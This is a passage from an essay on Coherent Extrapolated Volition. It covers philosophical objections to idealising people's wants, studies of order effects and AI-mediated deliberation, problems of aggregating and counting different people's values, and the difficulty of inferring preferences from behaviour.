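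It also follows that people can learn moral facts from predictions about themselves. If a trustworthy AI told you that after some thought you wouldn't want to eat cows, you would have learned something about whether it's right to eat them. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, however, needn't be making a mistake. It isn't trying to do what is right, so it isn't disagreeing with you about what is right. Yudkowsky therefore gives up the idea that a valid moral argument would persuade any mind that understood it.

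A standard objection is that if "good" meant "what extrapolation would lead me to want", asking whether extrapolated volition is good would be as pointless as asking whether bachelors are unmarried. But the question seems to be a real one, so the two can't mean the same thing. Yudkowsky replies that they can be the same without this being obvious, and that it may take long thought and many arguments to see it.

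That reply is fair, since many mathematical identities are not obvious. It removes an objection but gives no reason to accept the identity. Someone who learned that their extrapolated self approved of torture would probably conclude that the extrapolation had gone wrong. Yudkowsky can say that this reaction is one of the standards the procedure should respect, but his answer then depends heavily on whether people's present minds contain standards definite enough to pick out one procedure.

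### Why improve anyone's wants?

Even a definite procedure for idealising people would need a justification. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks why, if things are good because people want them, a theory of what is good should be based on any wants other than the ones people actually have.

His example is a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check the battery, because the time doesn't depend on your watch and a flat battery could mislead you. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, a new battery wouldn't make the watch more accurate. A theory on which our wants make things good seems to resemble the second case. There is no independent fact for better wants to track, so it's unclear what makes them better.

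Theories that use people's actual wants avoid this problem but give bad answers. For instance, a woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart even though they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. Improving her wants gives a more sensible answer. But Enoch thinks that if this is the only reason for improving them, philosophers are adjusting the theory to match answers they already believe on other grounds.

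The best reply comes from *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009). To find out which ice cream someone likes best, you might have them cleanse their palate between flavours, check that they are equally hungry each time, vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour, and make the test double-blind. These precautions help because they let the person react to the ice cream as it really is. You can see this without knowing the right answer, or believing that there is one apart from what the taster likes.

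Sobel thinks that information does the same for other desires. The woman wants the marriage she imagines, and in a sense she doesn't want the one she would get. Informing her gives her an accurate view of existing facts about what each option would be like, and her wants then settle what is good for her. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel seems right about cases like this one and Fred's boxes. But his argument justifies only giving people a more accurate picture, and Yudkowsky wants to improve them in other ways too. Fred might picture Steve's death with perfect accuracy and still want it. The procedure can leave out the hatred only by favouring Fred's wish to be free of it.

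In an essay on the limits of idealised values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of Harriet, who sadistically wants her co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't want this. Most people would side with the wish, but both desires are hers, and the fact that one is about the other doesn't explain why it should take priority. Carlsmith argues that correcting factual mistakes is the easy part of idealising someone's values, and that the idea of an idealised self may owe much of its appeal to this part. Most of the work is in making a person's conflicting desires and intuitions consistent, and the facts don't determine which ones to keep.

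Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel discusses, avoids idealised selves. He would go by what people actually want for its own sake and use information only to find out how they can get it. On this view, Fred wanted a diamond all along, and his disappointment with box A would suggest that he never wanted the box itself. Enoch replies that favouring these wants over a person's other wants also needs a justification. Hubin's approach would still cover most everyday help, including the lemonade. It would be much less useful to someone like Harriet, who already knows what she wants and doesn't like it.

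### Would the actual person listen?

Rosati (1995), who coined the term "Ideal Advisor", has a different worry about authority. A person's good should connect with what they care about, but the advisor may care about other things. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) describes someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor has to empathise with the friends to understand fully how this feels to them, but if she has no empathy herself, the advisor's wishes may mean nothing to her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them who loves chocolate would want it.

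Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that people's ideals about who to be are already part of what moves them. The tactless friend may wish she were kinder, and if so, she has her own reason to listen to a kinder self. This is close to Yudkowsky's reply about Fred and Steve. Beaulieu's reply works only for people who have the ideal, and a tactless person who is proud of her honesty may not want to be kinder.

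Norlin suggests a more modest standard, in which the advisor knows everything the actual person is capable of knowing instead of everything there is to know. Such an advisor would be much easier to recognise as that person, but might share more of the actual person's blind spots.

Carlsmith shows how strange the less modest version could be. No human brain could hold full information, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It shows him its ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrors and compute something he has no concept for, which it says is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith can create either that world or one full of happy puppies, and the galaxy brain warns him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculously bad mistake.

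By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree with the galaxy brain if he went through the process that produced it. But he would also agree after a process that brainwashed him, so agreement can't be enough for the galaxy brain to speak for him. He asks what a dog would value if it had full information. Few people deciding whether to put down a dog would want to consult a godlike being that used to be a dog, and it's hard to say exactly why humans are different.

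Yudkowsky's rules about distance would keep an AI from imposing the mirrors on someone who can't see their appeal, but the AI couldn't use those rules to determine whether the galaxy brain is right.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 argue that CEV can survive some problems that would defeat a theory of value. Railton wants to say what a person's good consists in, so his theory has to give a plausible answer in every case. CEV only has to help an AI estimate what people value, and an estimate can be useful without being perfect. This is a good defence of the engineering proposal, but a weaker one of the claim about "right", because there the ideal extrapolation is the thing the AI would have to estimate.

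### Comparing lives

Even if the actual person agrees to defer to a fully informed self, it may be impossible for any one self to be fully informed. Sobel argued in a 1994 article that some experiences exclude others. To compare all your possible first kisses, for example, a fully informed self would have to know what each would be like for you if you had never kissed anyone. After experiencing one, it could no longer experience the others that way.

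One way round this is to have the advisor live each possible life, forget it, live the next, and get all the memories back at the end. Sobel thinks this might drive the advisor mad or leave them unable to judge the lives properly. Remembering a devout life after also living as a cheerful atheist may be very different from living it.

Even a sane idealised self could be a bad judge. One used to near-perfection might see the actual person as we would see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. A person's outlook also changes over time, so your idealised self at twenty may give different advice from your idealised self at sixty.

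Rosati adds that fully appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others, or one of resolute obtuseness, requires being a certain kind of person. An advisor who could appreciate both might have to be so changeable that they had no stable personality on which to base a preference between them. Murphy (1999) quotes a related remark by Sobel that the limitations these theories remove help shape how we value things.

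Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. In *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of replies to Sobel, the writer gwern objects more generally that the argument seems to require that the advisor never make a mistake, a standard no moral system could meet. Gwern cites Stephen Campbell, who thinks the advisor could compare lives two at a time and produce a rough ranking, and Anton Tupa, who argues that the advisor could assess a life from facts about it without taking up the point of view of the person living it.

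Muehlhauser and crazy88 replace the single advisor with a parliament like Bostrom's, except that its members are simulated versions of one person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths. No version has to live every life, so none needs amnesia, and voting gives the AI a way to combine their conflicting advice. They admit that the parliament might still decide that the actual person is better off dead. If most paths lead to madness, members chosen at random could also be mad.

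These replies work well if the versions differ mainly in detail, since a rough ranking of lives is then good enough, but they help less if the versions want quite different things. A parliament will produce a decision, but it depends on who gets a seat and how the voting works, and somebody has to choose those rules.

### Experiences that change what a person values

Different versions of a person can come to want different things because the experiences that inform a person also change them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it. In a 2014 talk, *The Transformative Experience*, she gives the example of durian, a fruit whose taste people have compared both to ambrosia and to kissing a dead rat. If you have never tried it, you can't choose between durian and pineapple for breakfast by asking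 which taste you prefer, but the choice matters so little that you can flip a coin.

It matters more if the experience also changes what you care about. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book on the subject, Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and say it's wonderful, but that a human can't understand what it's like. Paul warns against simply trusting them, because they now have vampires' preferences.

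Paul thinks some real choices have the same structure. A man deaf from birth who has built his life around the Deaf community may be considering a cochlear implant. A happily child-free woman may learn that people like her are delighted once they become parents. Suppose she now rates her life without children at 80 out of 100 and parenthood at 30, but as a parent she would rate parenthood at 95 and her old life at 40. She should stay child-free if she goes by her present ratings, but have a child if she goes by the ratings she would have afterwards.

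Extrapolation doesn't obviously help a woman decide whether to have a child. She can't fully know what parenthood is like without being a parent, and becoming one changes how she rates the options. An AI could give its simulated version of her that experience, but the answer would then be a mother's. Without the experience, the simulated version would lack relevant information.

Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a person in an even worse position, who will prefer to be unmarried if they marry and to be married if they don't.

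Carlsmith gives an example that doesn't need any new sensation. A novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Full information about the world includes the novel's contents, so it seems her idealised self should read it. She now thinks the novel would brainwash her, but after reading it she would think it had helped her see more clearly. Both views are sincere, and the novel contains no new fact that settles which is correct.

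Paul advises people facing choices like these to ask whether they want to discover who they will become. That is a reasonable question to ask about one's own life, but it is less useful to someone deciding for another person, such as a teacher, who may help form the values the learner later uses to judge the decision.

### What in a person can become wise?

Extrapolation assumes that people have something in them that it can improve. Alex Flint, an AI alignment researcher, argues that CEV lacks a theory of what that something is. He imagines extrapolating a robot vacuum cleaner that has a map of a house, a way to plan its route, and the goal of clean floors. With a map of the whole Earth and a faster planner, the robot would try to clean every floor on the planet. It would know more and think faster, but it would never wonder whether clean floors are all that matters.

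Someone who has spent their life conforming to local customs may come to see that customs are useful but not sacred. Flint agrees with Yudkowsky that this kind of growth should guide an AI. But he thinks a procedure has to be built around whatever makes the growth possible, and we don't know what that is.

Flint asks, for example, why CEV has the AI consult the extrapolated person's wants rather than their dreams. Wants intuitively seem the more sensible choice, but he would like a theory that explains why before anyone relies on that intuition to govern the world.

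The surroundings in which an extrapolated person grows wise can also mislead them. AI researchers in a society that firmly believes in astrology might build a simulated world for the extrapolated person and adjust it until the planets influence people's lives, because they are sure this happens in reality. After thousands of years in the simulation, the person would be an expert on astrology but wrong about the world outside. We may be making similar mistakes without realising it.

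Like the Last Judge, the researchers would have trouble spotting the problem from the results, because real moral progress might look just as strange. They could ask an AI to work out what they meant by "wiser", but Flint suspects that it would examine their minds and find that they had no clear idea.

He hasn't shown that extrapolation is impossible. People recognise wisdom in their friends and grandparents without having a theory of it, and they can ask those people to explain themselves. That kind of check is possible when the extrapolated person differs only a little from the actual one, but it stops working as the extrapolated person gets harder to understand, which is also where CEV would be most needed.

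### When the order of arguments matters

A procedure could use the right part of the person and still give different answers depending on what that person hears first. Suppose Ana is undecided about closing zoos, with her support at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. If she first hears that captivity makes animals suffer, her support rises to 80. She has then begun to form a view, so hearing that zoos save species from extinction lowers it only to 70. If she hears the same arguments in the opposite order, her support falls to 20 and then rises only to 30.

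| What Ana hears first | Start | After the first argument | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captivity makes animals suffer | 50 | 50 + 30 = 80 | 80 − 10 = 70 |
| Zoos save species | 50 | 50 − 30 = 20 | 20 + 10 = 30 |

Ana ends up knowing the same facts and arguments in both cases, but she supports closing zoos in one and opposes it in the other. So there are two answers to the question of what Ana would want if she had heard all the arguments.

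The order in which people consider hypothetical cases affects their moral judgements. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers, other academics and people outside academia pairs of cases in different orders. These included versions of the trolley problem, in which you can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley towards one person or by pushing someone in front of it. The order changed the judgements of all three groups by similar amounts. It also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, they made some participants stop and consider other versions of the case before answering, but this didn't reduce the effect.

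These participants thought for minutes, but an extrapolation might cover years. The effect could fade over that time, or it could grow because people who reach a view early choose books and friends that suit it. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who meets Suzy, moves to Delaware with her, and ends up reading Seneca and spending time with libertarians. With different company, the same person would have found different arguments convincing.

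An extrapolation procedure could average over the possible orders. For Ana this gives (70 + 30) / 2 = 50, which is where she started, although neither order leaves her neutral. Averaging also gets complicated quickly, since ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders, and the procedure needs a rule for how much each order should count.

There is a better reason for returning Ana to 50. If she learned that she gives three times as much weight to whatever she hears first, she would probably call this a bias and try to correct it. She might then let each argument move her by 20 points, and the order would no longer matter. Yudkowsky wanted extrapolation to add this kind of self-knowledge. But this reason applies only if the person regards the influence as a mistake. Few people regard the influence of close friends they met by chance as a bias to remove from their values.

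The procedure could instead act only where the different orders lead to the same result. Suppose Ana would back stricter rules on the size of enclosures if her support for closing zoos was above 20, but would back closing them only if it was above 60. Both versions of her would want the stricter rules, but only one would want to close the zoos. A helper could then act on the rules and leave the decision about closing zoos to her. In effect, this treats the possible versions of Ana the way CEV treats different people, though agreement between people is a separate problem.

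I think this is the most useful reply for anyone who has to act on another person's behalf, because it rules out a lot. Carlsmith notes that none of his remotely plausible idealised selves wants to spend his resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him even if those selves disagree about everything else. Their agreement doesn't prove they are right, though, because some idea might corrupt every version of a person who encounters it. The approach may also offer no guidance on the choices people most want help with, such as whether to have a child.

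For those choices, Carlsmith thinks that people partly decide who to become. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self. What the friend would want after a certain process is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide what to do about it. He can still be wrong about some things, just as Fred is wrong about where the diamond is no matter who he decides to become.

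On this view, an idealised self is someone to consult. A helper could tell Ana that she would end up at 70 if she heard about suffering first and at 30 if she heard about extinction first, and she could weigh both facts. An AI acting for people who haven't yet made such choices would have to leave those choices open, as Yudkowsky's convergence clause requires for humanity's big decisions.

How much Ana should defer also depends on how sure she is of her values. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that people who are very unsure of their values have little to lose by trusting a long process of reflection. Someone with firm convictions could lose a great deal, because the process might lead her to give up something she now thinks is worth fighting for.

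## Would different people's extrapolated wants agree?

A helper could act for Ana on zoo enclosure sizes because both likely versions of her wanted stricter rules. CEV applies a similar test to everyone alive, so an AI built on it could do only what people would still agree on after extrapolation.

People who expect extrapolated wants to agree usually make three claims. The first is that people disagree about morality mostly because some of them have the facts wrong. The second is that reflection would remove the disagreements that remain once everyone has the facts. The third is that whatever people did agree on would be enough for an AI to act on. Someone can doubt the first two and still accept the third, because people who would never agree about God or taxes might all object to an AI turning them into paperclips.

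### Would knowing the facts be enough?

Religion is the best example for the view that people want different things because of factual mistakes. The al-Qaeda programmers in Yudkowsky's thought experiment would subordinate women to men, presumably because they think God wants this. If they learned that no god had ever said so, they would lose their main reason. Secular disagreements often depend on facts too. People who disagree about long prison sentences may all want less crime, and disagree only about whether long sentences reduce it.

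People can agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, imagines one person who would absolutely forbid excessive pollution and another who would absolutely forbid stopping people from driving however they like. Both could accept the same emissions figures. Each has what psychologists call a protected or sacred value, one that they refuse to trade against anything else.

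In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) think that deep disagreements like this are a normal part of any society. They borrow the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that people hold the detailed, "thick" morality of their own culture, and feel a breach of a local rule as strongly as a breach of one that every culture shares. They add that communities differ in which arguments they accept. Many distrust any conclusion that depends on a long chain of hypotheticals, partly because such chains make self-serving reasoning easy.

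Leibo and colleagues interpret CEV as assuming that all moral disagreement comes from misunderstanding, too little thought, or impulses that people's best selves would reject. Yudkowsky was less confident of this in his essay. He thought it quite unlikely that there was one grand moral theory for everyone to find. He also asked whether careful AI projects with different values would have anything left to fight over, and said he didn't know.

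None of these writers estimates how many moral disputes are really about facts. The examples suggest that better informed people would disagree less often, but not that they would agree on everything.

### Would reflection remove the rest?

Yudkowsky's main reason for hoping that people's extrapolated wants would agree is that people in every culture seem to wish they were better people. If those wishes point in similar directions, people who acted on them would become more alike. He admitted that he was going by his own impressions and called this reasoning worthless. History provides some support, since countries that abolished slavery have not generally been persuaded to bring it back. But people who call that progress are judging it by values that the change helped shape.

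Moral philosophers reflect on values professionally, and they still disagree. Baum's example is David Benatar, who argues that it is bad to harm people by bringing them into existence but not good to benefit them that way. Benatar concludes that having a child can be bad but never good, and that humanity should die out after the present generation. Baum presumes that Benatar didn't want this before he started doing philosophy, and concludes that reflection sometimes makes people's views worse.

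Baum has published a reply to Benatar, so the two men know the same argument and still disagree about whether humanity should continue. At least over a human career, reflection can create a large disagreement where common sense had none. A defender of CEV could point out that Benatar may be right, or that he might change his mind if he thought for longer.

It may also matter whether people reflect alone or together. Yudkowsky hoped that being together would make the extrapolated people nicer. But Baum points out that groups also suffer from groupthink and favour their own members, and that individuals working largely alone produced much of the best moral philosophy. A group might agree because its members found a good reason, or because nobody wanted to disagree with the others.

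Bill Hibbard, another early writer on AI safety, thought the extrapolation probably wouldn't converge. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard 2005), he argues that extrapolating people means predicting them, and that a prediction is a range of possible futures with different probabilities. There may be no single collective volition that holds across that range. He also objects to computing a "final" volition in advance, since history has never had a final state. He would prefer an AI that keeps interacting with people, learns to recognise their happiness and unhappiness, and combines these using a formula that gives heavy weight to the future.

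The objection about finality is partly a misreading of CEV, which is only a starting procedure. But Hibbard noticed that if the AI shuts down as a precaution because it can't find agreement, someone else can still build a superintelligent AI without looking for any. His own proposal doesn't avoid disagreement either, since somebody has to choose the formula.

### What happens when people talk it over

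Researchers can measure how a few hours or days of discussion affect disagreement, though they can't observe idealised reflection. In a deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a representative sample, bring the people together with briefing materials and experts, and then survey them again. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend in Texas for one of these polls, America in One Room. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from about 80% to about 40%. Participants both received new facts and discussed them, so we can't tell which caused the drop.

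An experiment with an AI mediator gave participants few new facts. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In groups of about five, UK residents each privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted statements that the group might endorse, and another predicted how each member would rank them. Participants ranked the most promising drafts and criticized the winner, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

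The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of an issue from the percentage on the other. In a group of five, a four-to-one split scores 80 − 20 = 60 and a three-to-two split scores 20, so one person joining the majority adds 40 points. Across 349 groups, the score rose by about eight points on average, roughly equivalent to one person switching in every fifth group. In one set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. After most rounds, though, participants reported that their own views hadn't changed.

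In another 75 groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without any mediation, and their agreement didn't increase. Apparently hearing the other side was not enough, and people agreed more when someone drafted a position they could share. An exploratory analysis found a similar effect when human mediators wrote the winning statement.

Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. The participants met for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually include. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of the nine, although the evidence was weaker for national pride, the minimum wage and net zero.

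| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit didn't change. The groups became keener on both asylum and national pride, so they didn't simply move to the left or the right. The researchers found no sign that bias in the AI's statements explained the shifts.

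In the newest follow-up, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (October 2026), some people reflected with an AI's guidance before joining a group discussion. During the discussion, the gap between the most extreme opinions in each group shrank by 0.56 points after AI-guided reflection, 0.45 in a "static" condition and 0.37 in the third condition. Opinions moved in the same overall direction in all three, which suggests that the AI wasn't steering people towards a particular view. The results mildly support the idea that thinking first helps people agree, although the researchers don't assume that a change of opinion is an improvement.

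These results are weak evidence about what people would want after idealised reflection. An hour of discussion leaves people with roughly the knowledge, intelligence and character they started with, whereas extrapolation is supposed to improve all three. Each experiment also drew its participants from a single country, and Tessler and colleagues excluded questions likely to provoke offensive comments, which removed some of the most divisive ones. For the same reasons, the lack of movement on Brexit after three hours is weak evidence about what thirty years of reflection would do.

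The Habermas Machine also looks for statements that people will endorse, but someone who accepts a well-drafted compromise may still want what they wanted before. It may therefore find a compromise where extrapolation would find a continuing disagreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection by the critic Volpe that aiming for consensus may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas never said discussion should be built around reaching consensus.

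Longer discussions would give better evidence, but people have limited time. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that even with an AI mediator, participants must still read, write and keep coming back, and it explores having AI representatives deliberate for them. A representative that argued for years on someone's behalf would come much closer to CEV. It would also need to predict how that person would respond to arguments they had never heard.

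### How much agreement does an AI need?

Defenders of CEV usually argue that people needn't agree about everything, because the AI leaves the options open where they disagree. Baum, who is sceptical of the proposal, accepts that how the AI combines people's views doesn't matter where everyone agrees.

More resources can also make agreement less necessary. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of two people who each want an apple. They may fight if there is only one, but they have no reason to if there are two. A superintelligent AI could presumably supply far more resources, so people with different values might each get a life they like without settling who is right.

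This works for what people want for themselves, but many moral wants concern how others live. Someone who thinks nobody should farm animals won't be satisfied with a vegetarian town of their own. If people remained evenly split on this after extrapolation, an AI that left the question open would let the farms continue. Waiting is reasonable when everyone can tolerate the present situation, but it favours one side when people disagree about that situation.

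Where an AI does have to choose, there may be no collective preference for it to find. Suppose three equally large groups rank three uses for some land:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forest | Housing | Farms |
| 2 | Housing | Farms | Forest |
| 3 | Farms | Forest | Housing |

Two of the three groups prefer forest to housing, two prefer housing to farms, and two prefer farms to forest. Whichever use the AI picks, there is another that two thirds of people prefer. This is Condorcet's paradox, from the eighteenth century. Gabriel adds that later theorists, starting with Kenneth Arrow, proved that every consistent rule for combining individual rankings breaks some mild condition of reasonableness.

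The strength of people's wants also counts in CEV, so farms might win if the third group cares far more than the others. But comparing strengths requires a common scale, which the proposal lacks. Baum's polluter and driver show how hard it would be to make one, because their opposing convictions would each register as infinitely strong. An AI could cap the strength of any want, but that would misrepresent people who really do refuse to trade.

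The Habermas Machine's designers had to make a similar choice. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that an earlier version could give everyone's preferences equal weight, consider only the most dissatisfied person, or do something in between. The later system uses rankings, so it doesn't have to compare how strongly people feel, and people have less reason to exaggerate. Exaggeration wouldn't be a problem for an AI that could read minds, but it would still need a way to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

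### When 80% agree on something terrible

Agreement could also be strong enough to act on and still be bad. If 80% of people stayed selfish after extrapolation, they might exclude the other 20% from the procedure. Yudkowsky worried that they might also pass a rule letting anyone do what they like with their own computing power, including creating and torturing innocent conscious beings. The 80% would lose nothing under this rule, so only the other 20% would object.

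His rule about coherence might protect the minority. In the scoring used earlier to illustrate it, 80 people who want something with a strength of 0.2 have a weight of 16 (80 × 0.2), and 20 people who oppose it with a strength of 0.9 have a weight of 18 (20 × 0.9). The 20 would block what the 80 want, but only because the 80 barely care about it. If the majority's strength rose to 0.5, its weight would be 40 and the minority would be outweighed. The minority might not have even this protection when it matters most, because the starting procedure may leave out the coherence rule.

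Yudkowsky rejected the obvious remedy of writing some rights into the starting procedure, partly because an AI could find an inalienable right only in the minds of people who believe in it. He argued that if most people wouldn't believe in that right on reflection, programming it in would impose a minority's moral view on everyone else. Christian Rovner objected that he wanted the minority to have power only over themselves. Yudkowsky replied that this would still decide for everyone how society should be organised. He also feared that an added rule might forbid something that made more sense than the programmers realised.

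A right doesn't protect the 20% if the majority can repeal it, but if nobody can, any mistake in it is permanent. Yudkowsky preferred to risk a cruel majority and rely on an off switch. If the result was terrible, he would consider extrapolating something else, such as a generic human with an initial push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. But programmers would then have to decide what counts as nice, which is the kind of decision he had hoped to avoid by leaving out rights.

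### Whose wants count

The figures of 80% and 20% only make sense once someone has decided who is in the 100%. Baum calls this the question of standing. Designers also have to decide how to find out what each person values (measurement) and how to combine the results (aggregation). Baum argues that they can't leave these decisions to the AI, because its answer would depend on how they had set it up. Similarly, women in the United States first gained the vote because men, who already had it, voted to give it to them.

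Children are a hard case. About a quarter of all people are under 15, and most elections exclude them. Yudkowsky includes them but doesn't think an infant's own mind should decide its future. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult. The expectation that it will become one comes from its genes and its parents, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's present psychology might turn it into a strange super-infant. He would let everyone else's wants help guide the child toward adulthood. That seems wise, but it means other people would settle almost everything about what happens to a baby, even though it counts as a full member of humankind.

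Yudkowsky would let the human majority decide the status of chimpanzees in a later round. Baum warns that, in the meantime, robots that learned their values only from people could make factory farming even crueller, especially if they replaced farmhands who felt some sympathy for the animals. Robots that also learned from the animals might treat them better, or might decide to set them free. Nobody knows how to read a cow's values from its behaviour, so counting cows' values would mean choosing someone to interpret them.

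Future people could vastly outnumber everyone alive, but no one can ask them what they want. They could count indirectly, through present people's concern for them, but estimates of that concern vary widely. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that found people discounting the future at rates from −6% to infinity per year. At 5% a year, a benefit a century from now counts for 1 / 1.05¹⁰⁰, or less than 1% of the same benefit today. At −6%, it counts for 1 / 0.94¹⁰⁰, or nearly 500 times as much as the same benefit today. Reflection might narrow this range, but an AI that started with too high a discount rate could use up resources that later generations would need.

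Counting AIs' wants raises the opposite problem, because a program can copy itself until it outnumbers everyone else. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), where Baum works, argues that people can also manipulate who counts (standing), how their values are measured, and how those values are combined (aggregation).

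Baum concludes that designers who use CEV impose less of their own morality than they otherwise would, but still impose some. This is a good argument against calling CEV neutral. It is a weaker argument for preferring fixed principles, because a designer who tells an AI to maximise welfare must also decide whether to count the welfare of cows, future people and AIs.

### Living with disagreement

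Leibo and colleagues would stop looking for a shared will. They think societies hold together despite differing values because people have ways of handling conflict, such as courts, legislatures and everyday norms. An AI should therefore, in their view, learn what is appropriate in each setting. Dark humour might suit an assistant for comedy writers but not one for a kindergarten. They expect any choice about a shared AI to disappoint some people, and they aim to keep those people willing to take part in society.

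*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also proposes many AI systems with different standards, but people would negotiate the standard for each role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming anyone else. People who could never agree on how to rank every possible future might still agree on these standards. The proposal doesn't depend on any company being impartially benevolent, which is unrealistic, according to the paper, while developers answer to investors and governments.

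If negotiations fail, the paper suggests that people can often run separate AIs, as long as these do little harm to others. Where the harm could be serious, it suggests that people might at least agree on minimum safety standards. This approach is sensible for the many AI systems that companies sell today. It is less clear how it would work for a single AI powerful enough to ignore every other party, which is the case CEV was meant for.

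A defender of CEV can accept much of this. People who want incompatible things might still agree, on reflection, that courts and elections should settle their disputes, and the AI could then let them do so. The defender can also object to relying on existing norms, since slave-owning societies considered slavery appropriate, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge. An AI that had learned only those societies' norms would have helped run the plantations, whereas one that extrapolated the owners' volition might have found that they would come to be ashamed of owning slaves.

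*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* has a better answer to slavery, because it calls for standards that nobody affected could reasonably reject. It also allows an AI to follow norms that people would agree to, when negotiation is too slow or expensive. But the AI then has to predict what people would accept if they were reasonable and had time to bargain, which is a modest form of extrapolation. The main differences from CEV are that each prediction covers one role instead of the whole future, and that the people concerned can still say it's wrong.

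## Can an AI learn what people would want on reflection?

To work out what Fred would want if he knew more, an AI must first learn what he wants now and where he goes wrong. It can watch what he does, but his behaviour depends on both his wants and his mistakes. Fred asked for box A because he wanted a diamond and wrongly guessed that it was there. An observer who didn't know about the guess would conclude that he wanted whatever was in box A.

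### The child who always takes the biscuit

Suppose a child takes a biscuit whenever someone offers one. The obvious explanation is that the child likes biscuits and is good at getting what they like. But the child might also hate biscuits and always pick what they want least, or take biscuits out of habit without wanting anything at all.

| The child | Value of a biscuit | Value of no biscuit | How the child chooses | Result |
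|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good chooser | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher value | Takes the biscuit |
| Perfectly bad chooser | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower value | Takes the biscuit |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes biscuits regardless | Takes the biscuit |

Watching the child for longer doesn't distinguish a good chooser from a perfectly bad one. A good chooser who loves biscuits and a perfectly bad chooser who hates them would both go to the trouble of climbing on a stool to reach the tin. Asking doesn't help either, because answering is also behaviour. A perfectly bad chooser who hated biscuits would say "I love biscuits", since that answer is likely to bring more of them.

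A helper ought to offer biscuits to the good chooser, hide the tin from the perfectly bad chooser, and leave alone the child who acts only from habit. Extrapolation makes the difference between them clearer. If they all became better at thinking, the good chooser would keep taking biscuits and the perfectly bad chooser would stop. The child who acts only from habit has no wants to extrapolate.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They model a person as a reward function R, which records how much the person values each outcome or action, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour, p(R), and contains all the person's errors. Even if an AI knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, every possible reward function fits that behaviour, because each can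 be paired with a planner that produces it.

The AI can't guarantee a small loss by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the AI does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the worst possible loss. They compare the situation to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

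### Why simplicity isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem. Scientists often use this preference to set aside contrived explanations, and it seems contrived to say that the child hates biscuits and always chooses wrongly.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the values and the planner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program that reproduces everything the child does is 1,000 bits long. No explanation can be much shorter, because it has to reproduce the same behaviour. Explaining the child as a creature of habit takes that program plus an instruction to follow it whatever the child values, perhaps 1,010 bits in total. Explaining the child as a good chooser takes the same program, a rule that assigns a value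 of 1 to whatever the child does, and an instruction to pick the highest value, perhaps 1,020 bits in total. Reversing both the values and the choosing gives the perfectly bad chooser, which might take 1,030 bits.

Even the good chooser in this calculation isn't a sensible account of a real child, because it implies that the child values everything they do, including putting their shoes on the wrong feet. A sensible account might be that the child likes biscuits, dislikes stomach aches, forgets that one leads to the other, and finds it harder to refuse when tired. It would also have to specify the strength of each tendency. If this account took 1,400 bits, an AI that preferred simple explanations would reject it.

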